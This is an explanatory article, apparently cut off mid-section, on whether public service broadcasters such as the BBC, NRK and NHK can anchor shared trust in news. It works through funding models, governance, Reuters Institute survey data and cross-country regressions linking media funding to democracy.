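# Can publicly funded media anchor trust when AI makes content cheap?

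## What are publicly funded media, and what would it mean to anchor trust?

Public service media are broadcasters and online services with a legal duty to serve the whole public. Public money covers all or part of their costs, and they are formally independent of government. The BBC in Britain, NRK in Norway, ARD in Germany and the ABC in Australia are examples. Most started in radio, added television, and now also run news sites, apps and podcasts.

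Together they had an income of €41 billion in 2024, and the public contributed an average of €3.60 per citizen per month, according to *Funding of Public Service Media* (2026) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). These figures are useful, but the EBU is the broadcasters' own association, and its claim that the public gets "exceptional value for money" is advocacy.

Governments give several reasons for funding public media, such as education, home-grown drama and minority languages. Another is that people who disagree about nearly everything may still need one source whose account of the facts they will all accept. This reason has gained weight as AI makes plausible news almost free to produce. The UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025), a consultation paper on the future of the BBC, rests partly on this idea and describes trusted news as critical for "building a shared understanding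 of the world".

### Public, state and subsidised private media

Public money funds very different kinds of outlets. The BBC is a public service broadcaster. Its Royal Charter, which works as its constitution, commits it to serving all audiences with impartial news, and its own editors decide what goes into a bulletin. RT, the Russian channel aimed at foreign audiences, is state media, meaning that the government controls its editorial line. The High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media's *The Economic Imperative of Investing in Public Interest Media* (2025), a statement by eleven economists including the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, uses RT as an example of propaganda spending. It cites an estimate that Russia spent over $1.5 billion on mass media in 2021, more than half of it on RT and the domestic broadcaster VGTRK.

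RTL Lëtzebuerg belongs to a private company, CLT-UFA, which provides Luxembourg's public service television under a 2022 agreement with the state. Hermanns and Lacourt (2025), in *Governance and funding of public service media*, point out that the European Media Freedom Act, the EU law that protects the independence of public broadcasters, leaves out private companies that take on limited public tasks for payment.

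An outlet's source of funding does not by itself determine what kind of outlet it is. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, a classification from the Media and Journalism Research Center, uses three tests. The funding test is whether direct state support makes up at least half the budget. The governance test is whether the government owns most of the outlet or fills most of its board on political grounds. The editorial test is whether journalists can make their own decisions about coverage. The editorial test is the hardest to judge and matters most, because a broadcaster can be funded almost entirely by public money and still report what ministers would rather it did not.

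An outlet's legal title is also a poor guide to its independence. When a government or party gains control of a formally independent broadcaster, which is called capture, the broadcaster often keeps its name and statute. In the November 2026 count in State Media Monitor's *Global Study*, only 95 of 588 state and public media outlets worldwide were editorially independent, so public service media in the full sense are a minority.

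### Who pays

Hardly any public broadcaster relies on one source of income. In 2024, licence fees and similar household charges brought in 44% of all income, state budgets 26.7%, special funds outside the state budget 5%, advertising 8.3% and other commercial activity 11.8%, according to EBU data that Slovenia's public broadcaster, RTV Slovenija, summarises in *Primerjalna analiza modelov financiranja javnih medijskih servisov v Evropi* (2026).

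A licence fee is a charge on households, set by law and earmarked for public service media. In its older form, only households with a television or radio have to pay. The British fee is £180 a year (Hibbs 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). Germany has charged households regardless of the devices they own since 2013, Switzerland since 2019 and Austria since 2024. The fee provides a steady income that does not pass through the yearly budget. But it is flat, so a poor household pays as much as a rich one unless it qualifies for an exemption, and politicians can let inflation reduce its real value by refusing to raise it. Several countries have abolished the fee. In 2015 it still supplied about 65% of the broadcasters' income.

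Finland and Sweden use an earmarked tax instead. People pay according to their income, up to a ceiling of about €160 a year in Finland in 2024, and the money goes into a fund outside the ordinary state budget. This is fairer to people on low incomes, though revenue can fall in a recession. Parliament can still limit the fund, as Finland's did by freezing its adjustment for inflation from 2025 to 2027.

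A broadcaster funded by annual appropriation gets its money from the general budget and competes for it every year with hospitals, schools and defence. This funding costs little to collect, but a minister who dislikes the broadcaster's news coverage may also help set its next budget. Some countries try to reduce that risk with a multi-year settlement, as Norway does, or with a formula. A formula can offer little protection, however. In 2023 Slovakia replaced its licence fee with a fixed 0.17% of national income, then cut the figure to 0.12% within the same year.

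Advertising usually supplements one of these. It reduces what the public pays, but it makes the broadcaster compete with private channels for advertisers and gives it a reason to chase the audiences those advertisers want. Spain moved away from advertising because it weakened the public service remit, Born and Lewis note in *Public service media*, a British Academy collection on how different countries fund and run their broadcasters. ARD still gets about 6% of its revenue from advertising.

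The label on the payment probably matters less than two practical questions: who can change the amount, and how quickly.

### Who is in charge

Arm's-length governance means rules that keep politicians from directly choosing a broadcaster's managers, budget or coverage. The usual arrangement has four parts. A charter or founding law sets out the broadcaster's duties. A supervisory board oversees the broadcaster on the public's behalf. Management, normally under a director-general, runs it day to day, and an outside regulator enforces standards.

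Countries combine these parts differently. In Britain, DCMS, the government department responsible for media, proposed the current design in *A BBC for the future*. Under that plan, a single board governs the BBC and answers for its services, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, remains outside it. The BBC fills at least half of the board's seats, but ministers still make key appointments to both the board and Ofcom, which Born and Lewis regard as a serious weakness. The government of the day also controls the renewal of the BBC's charter, which runs out on 31 December 2027.

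Germany spreads the power more widely. Each regional broadcaster in ARD has a broadcasting council, whose members come from a broad range of social groups, and the council elects the director-general. A separate board oversees the finances. The household charge goes through three steps:

1. The broadcasters estimate what they will need.
2. An independent expert commission, the KEF, checks whether those needs are justified and recommends an amount.
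3. The premiers of the sixteen federal states decide on the charge for the next four years, and all sixteen state parliaments must approve it.

The states may depart from the KEF's figure only for verifiable reasons. But they must agree unanimously, so a single state parliament can hold up the whole settlement, and such disputes have ended up in the Federal Constitutional Court.

Hermanns and Lacourt find that in most European countries the government takes no direct part in appointing the head of the public broadcaster. Belgium, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland and Italy are exceptions. Hermanns and Lacourt warn that practice may differ from the law.

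### Why the market supplies too little news

An invented example illustrates the classic economic case for public funding. Suppose a reporter's three-month investigation into unsafe surgery at a regional hospital costs £40,000. The hospital then changes its procedures, which benefits the 100,000 people living nearby by an average of £1 each. The story is worth £100,000 to the region, more than it cost, so somebody ought to report it.

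The newspaper must spend the whole £40,000 before it has a single copy to sell. Once the story is out, rivals can summarise it within the hour for next to nothing. AI makes the summary cheaper still, but somebody has to find the surgeons and get them to talk. The hospital is also safer for everyone, including people who never bought the paper. If 10,000 readers pay £1 each, the paper loses £30,000 on a story worth £100,000, so it does not send a reporter next time.

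In economics, a public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. For much of the twentieth century, advertising revenue hid this problem in news, but the High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media argues that this model has collapsed in the digital era. A compulsory charge avoids the problem by making everyone who benefits contribute.

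Not everyone accepts that they benefit from the BBC. When the Sunday Times reported a proposal to make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the licence fee, the British opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, replied that people who prefer Netflix to the BBC should be free to spend their money that way. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that everyone in the country benefits from the BBC to some degree (both are quoted in Hibbs). The public-good argument supports Burnham only where the benefits reach people who do not watch, which is plausible for an investigation into a hospital but doubtful for a quiz show.

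The argument has other gaps. Even if the market supplies too little news, a government could subsidise private newsrooms or charities instead of funding a public broadcaster. Free public news might also take audiences and income from private news, an effect known as crowding out. Some of the public money would then only replace reporting that already existed. The argument also assumes that a government can pay for journalism without damaging it.

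### What an anchor would have to do

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. A source can easily have one without the other. A careful newsroom may lose half its audience after a politician campaigns against it, and viewers may believe a state channel that lies to them, so more trust is not always an improvement.

Audiences find it hard to tell the difference. The Reuters Institute's *The importance of public service media for individuals and for society* describes media as "experience goods", which people can judge only by using them. News is arguably even harder to judge, because someone who has watched a report from a distant war still does not know whether it was true.

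Political hostility makes the problem harder. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards other parties. Surveys often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100, so a voter who gives their own party 80 and another party 30 has a gap of 50. Two people who disagree little about policy may still loathe each other's parties, and each may then dismiss any source that seems to belong to the other camp. They may also never hear that source because of selective exposure, which is choosing news that fits the views one already holds.

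Resilience to misinformation is a society's ability to keep false claims from spreading and being believed. It depends on news, but also on courts, statistical offices and election authorities. These are all part of what one might call shared epistemic infrastructure, the institutions that people who disagree can still use to settle what the facts are. A public broadcaster would anchor trust if it worked as part of that infrastructure. For example, if a rumour spread that officials had thrown away ballots, people on both sides would look up what the broadcaster had found, and most of them would take it as a strong reason to change their minds.

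The High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media compares public interest media to central banks, which provide the confidence an economy needs to work. The comparison helps up to a point, since people can use a currency without liking the bank behind it. However, a law can't make people believe a news bulletin the way it can make them accept a banknote.

A broadcaster that could do this job would have to meet five conditions.

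1. **Most people use it.** A source that only older or better-educated people consult cannot settle arguments among everybody else.
2. **People in opposing political camps trust it.** The national average can mislead here. If 90% of one camp and 30% of an equally large one trust the broadcaster, the average is a respectable 60%, and the broadcaster is useless for settling disputes between them.
3. **It is accurate.** This includes correcting its mistakes quickly and in public. Otherwise the anchor holds people to false beliefs.
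4. **No government controls it.** A government that can replace the editors can put an end to accurate reporting whenever it likes, and until it does, opposition voters have good reason to be suspicious.
5. **Its reports reach people recognisably through whatever channel they use.** Someone may meet the broadcaster's work in a social media clip, or in the reply of an AI assistant, a chatbot or search tool that answers questions in its own words. If they cannot tell where the information came from, the broadcaster's reputation does nothing to help them judge it.

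These are matters of degree, and they can conflict. A newsroom could win the trust of both camps by leaving out every fact that embarrasses either of them, but its reporting would then not be worth much.

### Correlation and cause

Much of the evidence on public media compares countries, and it is easy to read too much into these comparisons. For instance, Johnson and Wilkie write in the collection edited by Born and Lewis that the countries that spend most on public media also tend to have the highest trust in them. According to RTV Slovenija, Norway's public broadcaster had an income of €103 per inhabitant in 2024, and Poland's had €25. If a survey found that Norwegians trusted their broadcaster more than Poles trusted theirs, the reason might be that the money paid for better journalism, or that Norwegians were willing to pay because they already trusted the broadcaster. Or a long history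 of honest government might have made Norwegians more willing both to pay taxes and to trust institutions of every kind, in which case a larger budget would not raise trust in Poland.

Adding more countries does not solve the problem, because wealth, honest government and well-funded broadcasters tend to occur together. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

A natural experiment gives stronger evidence of cause because it uses a change that reached some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a mountain ridge might block a new transmitter's signal to half the villages in a district. If the two groups of villages were alike beforehand and their political attitudes later diverge, the broadcasts are the likely cause. Researchers still have to check that the ridge did not also separate rich villages from poor ones, or one party's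 strongholds from another's.

Even a clean result of this kind is evidence only about what happened when people in one place gained a particular channel at a particular time. Doubling the budget of a channel that everyone already receives could have a different effect. Funding reforms seldom help researchers estimate that effect, because they usually reach a whole country at once. When Austria changed its household charge in 2024, no part of the country kept the old system for comparison.

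## Who trusts and uses public service news?

Two of the five conditions for an anchor concern the audience: that most people use the broadcaster, and that people in opposing political camps trust it. Surveys can check both, though they can't show why people answer as they do. The most useful recent survey is the *Digital News Report* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In January and February 2026, the institute polled about 2,000 people online in each of 48 markets, nearly all of them countries. Across these markets, 37% said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since 2015.

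Each sample resembles its national population in age, gender and region but leaves out people who are not online. Many of those people are old and probably watch a lot of public television, so the survey may somewhat understate how much people use and like public broadcasters.

### Do people think public news is good for the country?

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 26 of the markets, 21 of them in Europe, whether news from public service broadcasters has a good or bad effect on national life. On average, 37% said the effect was positive, 22% negative and 35% neither, according to *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026). The remaining 6% presumably did not know.

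The net score, which is the positive share minus the negative share, averages +15. It ranges from +48 in Norway (58% positive, 10% negative) to -23 in Serbia (22% positive, 45% negative). Eighteen countries have clearly positive scores, though South Korea, Spain and Romania only just qualify. Scores in the Czech Republic, Poland and the UK are close to zero. In Italy, Croatia, France, Slovakia and Serbia, more people think public service news does harm than think it does good.

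These are opinions about an effect, and they could be wrong in either direction. The question gave one broadcaster as an example but asked about public service broadcasters in general, so German answers probably mix views of ARD with views of ZDF, the other big national broadcaster. The Reuters Institute adds that people's feelings about a broadcaster as a whole may have influenced their answers about its news. For example, someone who resents paying the licence fee might well have said "negative" without thinking much about the bulletins.

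### How closely these views follow trust in news

The Reuters Institute found a strong relationship (R² = 0.72) between a country's net score and the share of its people who trust news overall.

To see what that number means, imagine having to guess all 26 net scores without knowing anything about the countries. The best single guess is the average, +15, which would be 33 points too low for Norway and 38 points too high for Serbia. Square each of the 26 errors and add them up. Now plot the countries on a chart, with trust in news on one axis and the net score on the other, and draw the straight line that fits them best. Guess again, this time reading each country's score off the line. The errors will be smaller, and R² is the proportion by which the squared total shrinks:

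R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line ÷ squared errors around the average)

The R² of 0.72 means that trust in news accounts for 72% of the variance in countries' net scores, which is a lot for survey data. An R² of 0 would mean that knowing how much a country trusts news doesn't help predict its net score at all, and an R² of 1 would put every country exactly on the line. Romania is an exception, with a slightly positive net score even though only 23% of Romanians trust the news. Some countries with more trust in news have negative scores.

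R² is the same if the two variables swap axes, so it can't be used to determine which one causes the other. A good public broadcaster might raise trust in all news, because it supplies much of what people see or because its rivals have to match its standards. *Examining trust in public service news providers* (Pickering and Sunahara, 2025) calls this the "rainmaker" effect. But people who trust news in general may also trust the public broadcaster for that reason, and honest government may again increase both kinds of trust.

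Norway fits all of these explanations. 53% of people there trust the news, and NRK is the most trusted brand in the survey, according to the Reuters Institute's *Norway* (2026). Trust in Norwegian news brands has also risen substantially in recent years, most for commercial outlets such as the tabloids VG and Dagbladet and for Klassekampen, a partisan newspaper. NRK may have helped create a market in which even tabloids have to be reliable, but Norwegians may also just be trusting in general.

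The same pattern appears among individuals. Of the people who trust most news, 57% think public service news has a positive effect and 10% think it has a negative one. Of those who do not trust news, 21% think the effect is positive and 44% think it is negative. The net scores are +47 and -23, a gap about as wide as the one between Norway and Serbia.

People who use a public broadcaster's news are more positive about its effect than people who don't. In Britain, 39% of people who use BBC news are positive about public service news, compared with 14% of those who don't. The figures are 52% and 22% for NHK in Japan, and 66% and 36% for NRK in Norway. Jim Egan, lead author of the *Digital News Report*, argues in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that getting critics to use public media more often is probably the key to changing their minds. He may be right, but these figures can't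 show it, because people who dislike a broadcaster tend to avoid its news. Personal experience of the programmes also can't fully explain people's views, since Norwegians who don't use NRK's news are almost as positive as Britons who use the BBC's.

### Left and right

In all 26 countries, views of public service news vary with political leaning. People on the left are usually the most positive and people on the right the least. Whether public service news can anchor trust depends more on how positively each side views it than on the size of the gap between them.

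In Finland the net score is +63 on the left and +18 on the right, so despite the wide gap, both sides think public service news does more good than harm. In Australia, where the overall score is +28, Egan reports +65 on the left and +3 on the right. A national sample of 2,000 may include only a few hundred people who place themselves on the right. If it had 400, the margin of error on their net score would be about eight points either way, so the safest reading is that the Australian right is evenly divided.

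In the UK, the net score is +18 on the left and -36 on the right. The gap is smaller than Australia's, but the left is positive on balance and the right is negative, a split that the national score of about zero doesn't show.

The United States has the widest gap. In 2025 the Trump administration removed about $1.1 billion in federal funding, which led the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the body that had supported local stations, to close early the next year. Germany and Spain also have large gaps, while Norway has a smaller one. The University of Bergen's *Nyhetsbruk 2026* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same survey, describes opinion there as politicised, but less so than elsewhere.

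Italy reverses the usual order, with the left, at a net score of -20, much more negative than the right. Under a right-wing government, Rai, the Italian public broadcaster, has had leadership changes and editorial interventions that many people see as tightening political control. In France the centre is the most positive group, and the right, whose politicians have attacked public media, is negative. In Slovakia, where the government abolished the old broadcaster and set up a new one, every part of the political spectrum is negative.

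The right is usually more hostile to public broadcasters, perhaps because many public newsrooms do lean left. Its supporters may also object in principle to making people pay for news, or they may have picked up the view from politicians who attack the broadcaster. The survey can't separate these explanations. Italy is evidence against the idea that being right-wing makes people dislike public broadcasters everywhere. Italians seem to give lower ratings to a broadcaster that they believe the other side controls, though this is only one country.

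### What supporters value and critics dislike

The Reuters Institute asked people with a positive or negative view of public service media to choose their reasons from a list. Of those with a positive view, 61% said it gives everyone access to important national and regional news, and 54% said its news is trustworthy. About 40% chose each of the other options, including high quality and freedom from commercial or political influence.

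The critics' most common complaint, made by 71% of them, was that political or other interests influence public service news. Another 47% said it fails to provide trustworthy news, and between 36% and 45% said it is out of touch with ordinary people, dwells too much on certain issues or covers too narrow a range of opinion. Very few were concerned about its effect on commercial rivals, which much of the industry argues about. People who think public service news has a positive effect are twice as likely to pay for online news as people who think it has a negative one. This is weak evidence on whether public service news crowds out commercial news, since people who are keen on news are more likely both to pay for it and to value public broadcasting.

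The 71% is a share of the critics, who make up 22% of respondents, so it represents roughly one respondent in six. But doubts about independence extend well beyond the critics. A majority of supporters described public service news as free from commercial or political influence only in Sweden, Australia and the United States. Many people seem to value a broadcaster while suspecting that it is under outside pressure.

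The critics also differ from one another. Egan says that in certain countries part of the public rejects public service media almost as a matter of political identity. The Reuters Institute found that negative views more often come from people who follow little news of any kind and trust little of it. Clearer or more relevant reporting might help a broadcaster reach the second group, but it probably won't win over many of the first.

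### Trusting the news and doubting its effect

People can trust a broadcaster even if its net score is low. The Reuters Institute, which measures trust in particular news brands separately, says that public service news in many cases has significantly higher trust and reach than opinions of its social effect would suggest.

To measure brand trust, the institute asks people to rate how trustworthy a brand's news is from 0 to 10. It counts those who answer 6 or more as trusting the brand and those who answer 4 or less as not trusting it, and leaves out people who have never heard of it. A 6 therefore counts as much as a 10. The question about social effect offers only five positions, from very negative to very positive, so someone who is only mildly positive can easily choose the middle one.

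The two questions also measure different judgements. A conservative viewer in England who turns to the BBC for election results and flood warnings, and finds them accurate, might give BBC news 7 out of 10. Without contradicting herself, she might also think that the BBC's choice of subjects pushes the country to the left, and answer that its effect on national life is negative. Similarly, a viewer in Prague could believe the evening bulletin on Czech public television and still be tired of the political fights over who runs the broadcaster.

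Brand trust matters more than perceived social effect for settling a factual dispute. If a rumour spreads about discarded ballots, the English viewer's trust score of 7 suggests that she might believe the BBC's report on it. Her view of the BBC's social effect matters more for its survival, because it will influence whether she votes for a party that promises to cut the broadcaster's funding. The near-zero scores for social effect in the UK and the Czech Republic are therefore a warning about political support, not evidence that the public has stopped believing the news.

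Neither measure shows whether a broadcaster deserves to be trusted, as the Reuters Institute itself stresses about its brand scores.

### Reach and age

Trust is of little use if people never see the reports. The *Digital News Report* found that 54% of people now get news from social and video networks and 51% from news sites and apps. Public broadcasters also post on those networks, so some of the 54% see their work there. But their reports appear among other people's posts, which makes it easier to miss who made them.

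Most public broadcasters built their reputations on television, but many young people have stopped watching television news. Of the people aged 18 to 34 who had ever taken it up, only 51% still used it. Broadcasters need some other way to reach young people who don't watch, including those who never took it up.

Even a popular broadcaster in a rich country faces job cuts and competition from influencers. The Reuters Institute judges that Norwegian public service media have handled the move to digital well, but the public broadcaster NRK announced in early 2026 that it would cut 150 full-time posts. During the 2025 election campaign, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, appeared on a YouTube channel run by a group of male influencers. The appearance drew nearly 480,000 views in a country of 5.6 million people, without needing an NRK journalist. Influencers have not replaced newsrooms,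 however. The University of Bergen reports that they are seldom anyone's only source of news, and that Norwegians find them more entertaining but less reliable.

The survey measures reach by asking people which news brands they remember using in the past week. Someone who watched a clip without noticing the logo will not mention the broadcaster that made it, so the survey probably undercounts public service news on social networks. The undercount is partly fair here, because a broadcaster has to be recognised to anchor trust.

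### Why the BBC divides people more than NHK

The Reuters Institute's figures show that political divides differ between countries, but not what causes them. To study the BBC and NHK in more depth, the political scientists Pickering and Sunahara commissioned 19 monthly surveys in England and Japan from December 2022 to June 2024, with about 11,000 English and 29,000 Japanese respondents. People rated their trust in the BBC or NHK, in newspapers and television generally, and in news on social media, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). The averages were as follows.

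| | Public broadcaster | Traditional news | Social media news |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3.55 (BBC) | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Japan | 3.11 (NHK) | 3.79 | 3.40 |

Pickering and Sunahara describe trust in the BBC as high. It is high compared with trust in social media, but the BBC's average is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, and almost identical to the average for traditional news as a whole. In Japan, people trust NHK less than either social media or traditional news. This weakens the case, at least in Japan, for the rainmaker idea that a public broadcaster raises trust in traditional news.

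Pickering and Sunahara then used regression, which estimates how trust changes with one characteristic while holding others constant. They included age, sex, education, party, left-right position, and trust in other people and in the government. Graduates trusted both broadcasters more than non-graduates did, and the oldest respondents were also somewhat more trusting.

Politics mattered in both countries, but more in England. Trust in the BBC fell by about 1.25 points from the far left of the political scale to the far right, while trust in NHK fell by about 0.5 points. Party mattered as well as position on the scale. Conservative voters trusted the BBC 0.71 points less than otherwise similar Labour voters, and 1.18 points less than Liberal Democrats. In Japan, supporters of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed for most of the post-war period, trusted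 NHK slightly more than people with no party.

That last result is easy to overstate, because supporters of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party trusted NHK even more, by about 0.4 points. People who backed minor parties trusted it about a point less than the Constitutional Democrats' supporters did. Trust in NHK does differ by party in Japan, but the largest gap is between supporters of the main parties and supporters of minor ones.

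Pickering and Sunahara attribute the difference to how each country governs its broadcaster. The BBC has editorial independence, and Conservative politicians have long attacked it and called for an end to the licence fee. NHK is also funded by household fees, but Japan's parliament, the Diet, must approve its budget, so coverage that strongly criticises the government can lead to a dispute over its funding. Partly for this reason, NHK sticks to established facts and avoids controversy. In their account, this caution protects NHK from the worst partisan hostility but also makes it less likely to stand out to viewers.

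The explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it. England and Japan differ in many ways besides broadcasting law, including their newspapers and party systems, and two cases are too few to isolate one cause. Some Japanese history also counts against the explanation. In the 2010s, allies of the prime minister Shinzo Abe put pressure on NHK because they thought it leaned left, and people on the left then accused it of giving in. One of the study's own results also fits poorly. Each extra point of trust in the government goes with about 0.4 points more trust in either broadcaster, but if parliamentary control made NHK look like part of the state, the link should be much stronger for NHK than for the BBC.

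Pickering and Sunahara also did not ask which news people used, and they left out income because more than a third of respondents would not give it. They recorded how English respondents had voted in 2019 but which party Japanese respondents usually supported, so the gaps in trust between party supporters are not strictly comparable across the two countries. Their models explain 29% of the variation in trust in each broadcaster, so most of the variation between individuals comes from things they did not measure. The comparison between countries explains 72%, mainly because national averages smooth out individual differences.

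Together with the Reuters Institute's survey, the study also shows how much trust and approval can differ. The English gave the BBC a higher average trust score than the Japanese gave NHK, yet Japan has a clearly positive net score for the effect of public service news on national life, and the UK does not. This contrast is only suggestive, because the surveys asked different questions in different years and people in different countries may use rating scales differently. But it fits the idea that a cautious broadcaster can avoid alienating people without earning much trust, while a more assertive one earns more trust overall but loses the trust of a large part of one political camp.

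## Does more public money bring more trust?

Countries that spend more on public media tend to have more trusting publics and healthier democracies. It is much less clear whether the spending helps cause this, because rich and honestly governed countries tend to do well on all these measures. Tracking trust within one country after its funding changes would give better evidence. Recent decisions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain may eventually provide some, but none has yet shown an effect on trust.

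### Funding and democracy in 33 countries

Neff and Pickard's *Funding Democracy* (2021) is one of the most detailed comparisons, covering 33 countries from Norway to Tunisia. They studied the health of each country's democracy, not trust, so their results are only indirect evidence about trust. They used the 2019 Democracy Index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index scores each country out of 10 on its elections, the functioning of its government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The scores come mainly from expert judgement, with some survey data.

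For each country, Neff and Pickard collected the public broadcasters' total income, how much of it was public money, and their share of the audience. Most of the figures date from 2018 or 2019, but Tunisia's income figure is from 2012 and Cabo Verde's audience share is from 2007. They converted income to international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Figures for ten of the 33 countries follow.

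| Country | Democracy score | Total funding per head | Public funding per head | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 9.87 | $115 | $111 | $66,832 |
| New Zealand | 9.26 | $70 | $27 | $43,953 |
| Canada | 9.22 | $38 | $27 | $51,342 |
| Germany | 8.68 | $166 | $142 | $56,278 |
| United Kingdom | 8.52 | $129 | $81 | $46,901 |
| Japan | 7.99 | $55 | $53 | $43,236 |
| United States | 7.96 | $10 | $3 | $62,997 |
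| Botswana | 7.81 | $18 | $18 | $18,064 |
| Italy | 7.52 | $66 | $45 | $44,248 |
| India | 6.90 | $2 | $1 | $6,186 |

Countries that spend a lot of public money on media tend to score near the top, but there are many exceptions. Canada and New Zealand spend about $27 per person and score above 9. Italy spends $45 per person and scores lower than the United States, which spends $3.

To find the overall pattern, Neff and Pickard first ranked the countries on each measure. Norway, for example, ranks first for democracy and fifth for total funding, while the United States ranks 19th and 27th. Neff and Pickard then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

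The democracy score correlates with total funding per head at 0.75 and with public funding per head at 0.683. It also correlates with GDP per head at 0.732, so a country's wealth predicts the health of its democracy about as well as its spending on public media does. The correlation with audience share is weaker, at 0.384, though some of the audience data are poor.

The share of a broadcaster's income that comes from the public is only weakly correlated with the health of a country's democracy (0.175). Healthy democracies tend to have large public broadcasters, but these may also earn a lot from advertising or programme sales. Neff and Pickard found that the correlation rises a little but remains weak if they leave out New Zealand, which funds its media in an unusual way, and Botswana and Tunisia, whose public media are not independent.

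The choice of countries also affects the results. Neff and Pickard included only full or "flawed" democracies, and mostly took the highest-ranked ones in each region, because they wanted to study public service media rather than state media. That is reasonable, but it leaves out rich autocracies that spend heavily on television they control. Including them would probably have weakened the link between public media funding and democracy. The sample also leaves out Poland and Hungary, where public broadcasters have come under intense political pressure.

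### Five types of system

Money is only part of what distinguishes NRK from Tunisian state television. Neff and Pickard therefore also recorded whether each country had five rules:

1. a licence fee or a similar charge that ties the broadcaster's funding to the public
2. funding for several years at a time
3. a law or charter that makes the broadcaster an independent institution
4. a separation between the supervisory board and the managers
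5. a way of choosing the board and top managers that no single politician controls

They then sorted the countries with hierarchical cluster analysis. This method starts with each country in its own group, merges the two most similar groups, and keeps merging until only a few remain. They measured similarity by funding per head, the public share of income, audience share and the five rules. The sorting did not use the democracy scores, so comparing those scores across the groups afterwards is informative.

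| Type | Countries | Democracy score | Total funding per head | Public share of income | Audience share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Corporatist | Norway, Sweden, Iceland, Denmark, Germany, UK, Mauritius | 9.07 | $122 | 74% | 55% |
| Liberal-Pluralist | New Zealand, Canada, Uruguay, Argentina, Spain, France | 8.38 | $49 | 74% | 11% |
| Direct Funding | Ireland, Italy, Cabo Verde, South Korea, South Africa, Israel, Czech Republic, Japan, Finland, Lithuania | 8.01 | $51 | 72% | 24% |
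| Commercial–Public | US, Australia, Estonia, Taiwan, Latvia, India, Chile, Colombia | 7.79 | $21 | 53% | 12% |
| State-administered | Botswana, Tunisia | 7.27 | $11 | 82% | 30% |

"Democratic Corporatist" is an older label for the northern European pattern, in which professional journalism is strong and the state plays an active part in the media. This group has the most money, the largest audiences and the healthiest democracies. Mauritius is an odd member of the group. Its public broadcaster has 100% of the television audience because it is a monopoly.

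The state-administered systems get the largest share of their income from public money and have the lowest democracy scores. There are only two of them, but they are a reminder that public funding is no achievement without independence. Every country in the Direct Funding group has a licence fee or something similar, yet the group's average democracy score is lower than that of the Liberal-Pluralist group, where only France had one.

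### Is steady funding what matters?

Neff and Pickard used regression to estimate how each rule relates to the democracy score, holding the other four constant. Multiyear funding is the only consistent predictor. It has a statistically significant link with the overall score and with each of the five components, meaning that links this strong would seldom appear by chance. The licence fee has a significant link only with political participation.

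Together the five rules account for half of the variance in the overall scores. They account for less of it in elections and civil liberties, where the regression as a whole is not significant, so the results for multiyear funding deserve less weight there. With the other rules held constant, political participation is lower in countries that separate the board from the managers, which is the opposite of what good governance ought to produce.

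Only seven of the 33 countries have multiyear funding, and all seven are rich. Because the regressions do not include GDP, they can't separate the effect of steady funding from the effect of wealth. Steady funding would plausibly help, since a broadcaster that knows its income for the next four years can plan and doesn't have to ask politicians for money just after criticizing them.

Some of the apparent benefit of multiyear funding is probably just the benefit of being a rich country, based on a rough check using Neff and Pickard's data. The seven countries with multiyear funding have an average democracy score of 9.2, and the other 26 average 7.9, a gap of 1.3 points. Six of those 26 are richer than the UK, the poorest of the seven, and they average 8.6. The gap among rich countries is therefore 0.6 points, about half as large.

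The classification is also debatable in places. Australia counts as having multiyear funding because of a convention from 1989. But Ricketson and Mullins describe how governments abandoned the agreed amounts and made cuts in 1996–97 and 2014–15, in the collection of country studies that the British Academy (2026) submitted to the BBC charter review. The regressions also provide very little evidence about the value of independent legal status, because 31 of the 33 countries have it.

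### How much of the link is wealth?

Neff and Pickard acknowledge that GDP is correlated with both funding and democracy, and they do not claim that funding matters more than GDP. They do not estimate how much of the link between funding and democracy remains once GDP is held constant, but their published correlations are enough for a rough calculation.

It needs three correlations. Democracy and public funding per head have a correlation of 0.683, democracy and GDP per head 0.732, and public funding and GDP per head 0.692. If D stands for democracy, F for public funding and G for GDP, the partial correlation between democracy and funding is

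r(DF, holding G constant) = (r_DF − r_DG × r_FG) ÷ √[(1 − r_DG²) × (1 − r_FG²)]

The product r_DG × r_FG is the correlation that democracy and funding would have if the only connection between them were that both go with wealth. It comes to 0.732 × 0.692 = 0.507, so wealth alone could produce most of the observed 0.683. The top of the fraction is what is left over. The bottom adjusts for the fact that democracy and funding both vary less once the part that goes with GDP has been removed. Putting in the numbers gives

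(0.683 − 0.507) ÷ √[(1 − 0.536) × (1 − 0.479)] = 0.176 ÷ 0.492 ≈ 0.36

When GDP is held constant, the correlation between public funding and democracy falls from 0.68 to about 0.36. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which drops from 47% to 13%. With only 33 countries, the margin of error around 0.36 is wide, from roughly zero to 0.6. Holding public funding constant instead leaves a correlation of about 0.49 between democracy and GDP.

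A modest link between public funding and democracy remains after allowing for GDP, and it probably isn't due to chance. But countries with honest courts or a long history of democracy might both fund their broadcasters well and score highly, so allowing for these factors could reduce the 0.36 further. If good public media made countries richer, allowing for GDP would remove part of a real effect, but any effect of public media on wealth is probably small.

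### Funding and trust itself

The EBU's *Democracy and Public Service Media* (2021) comes closer to the question of trust. It compares figures for public media in up to 51 countries in and around Europe with surveys and international indices. The EBU says it wants to help its member broadcasters with "crafting narratives and messages to advance the cause". It warns that correlation is not causation, but puts the heading "Investment in PSM pays off in terms of fighting fake news" above a correlation.

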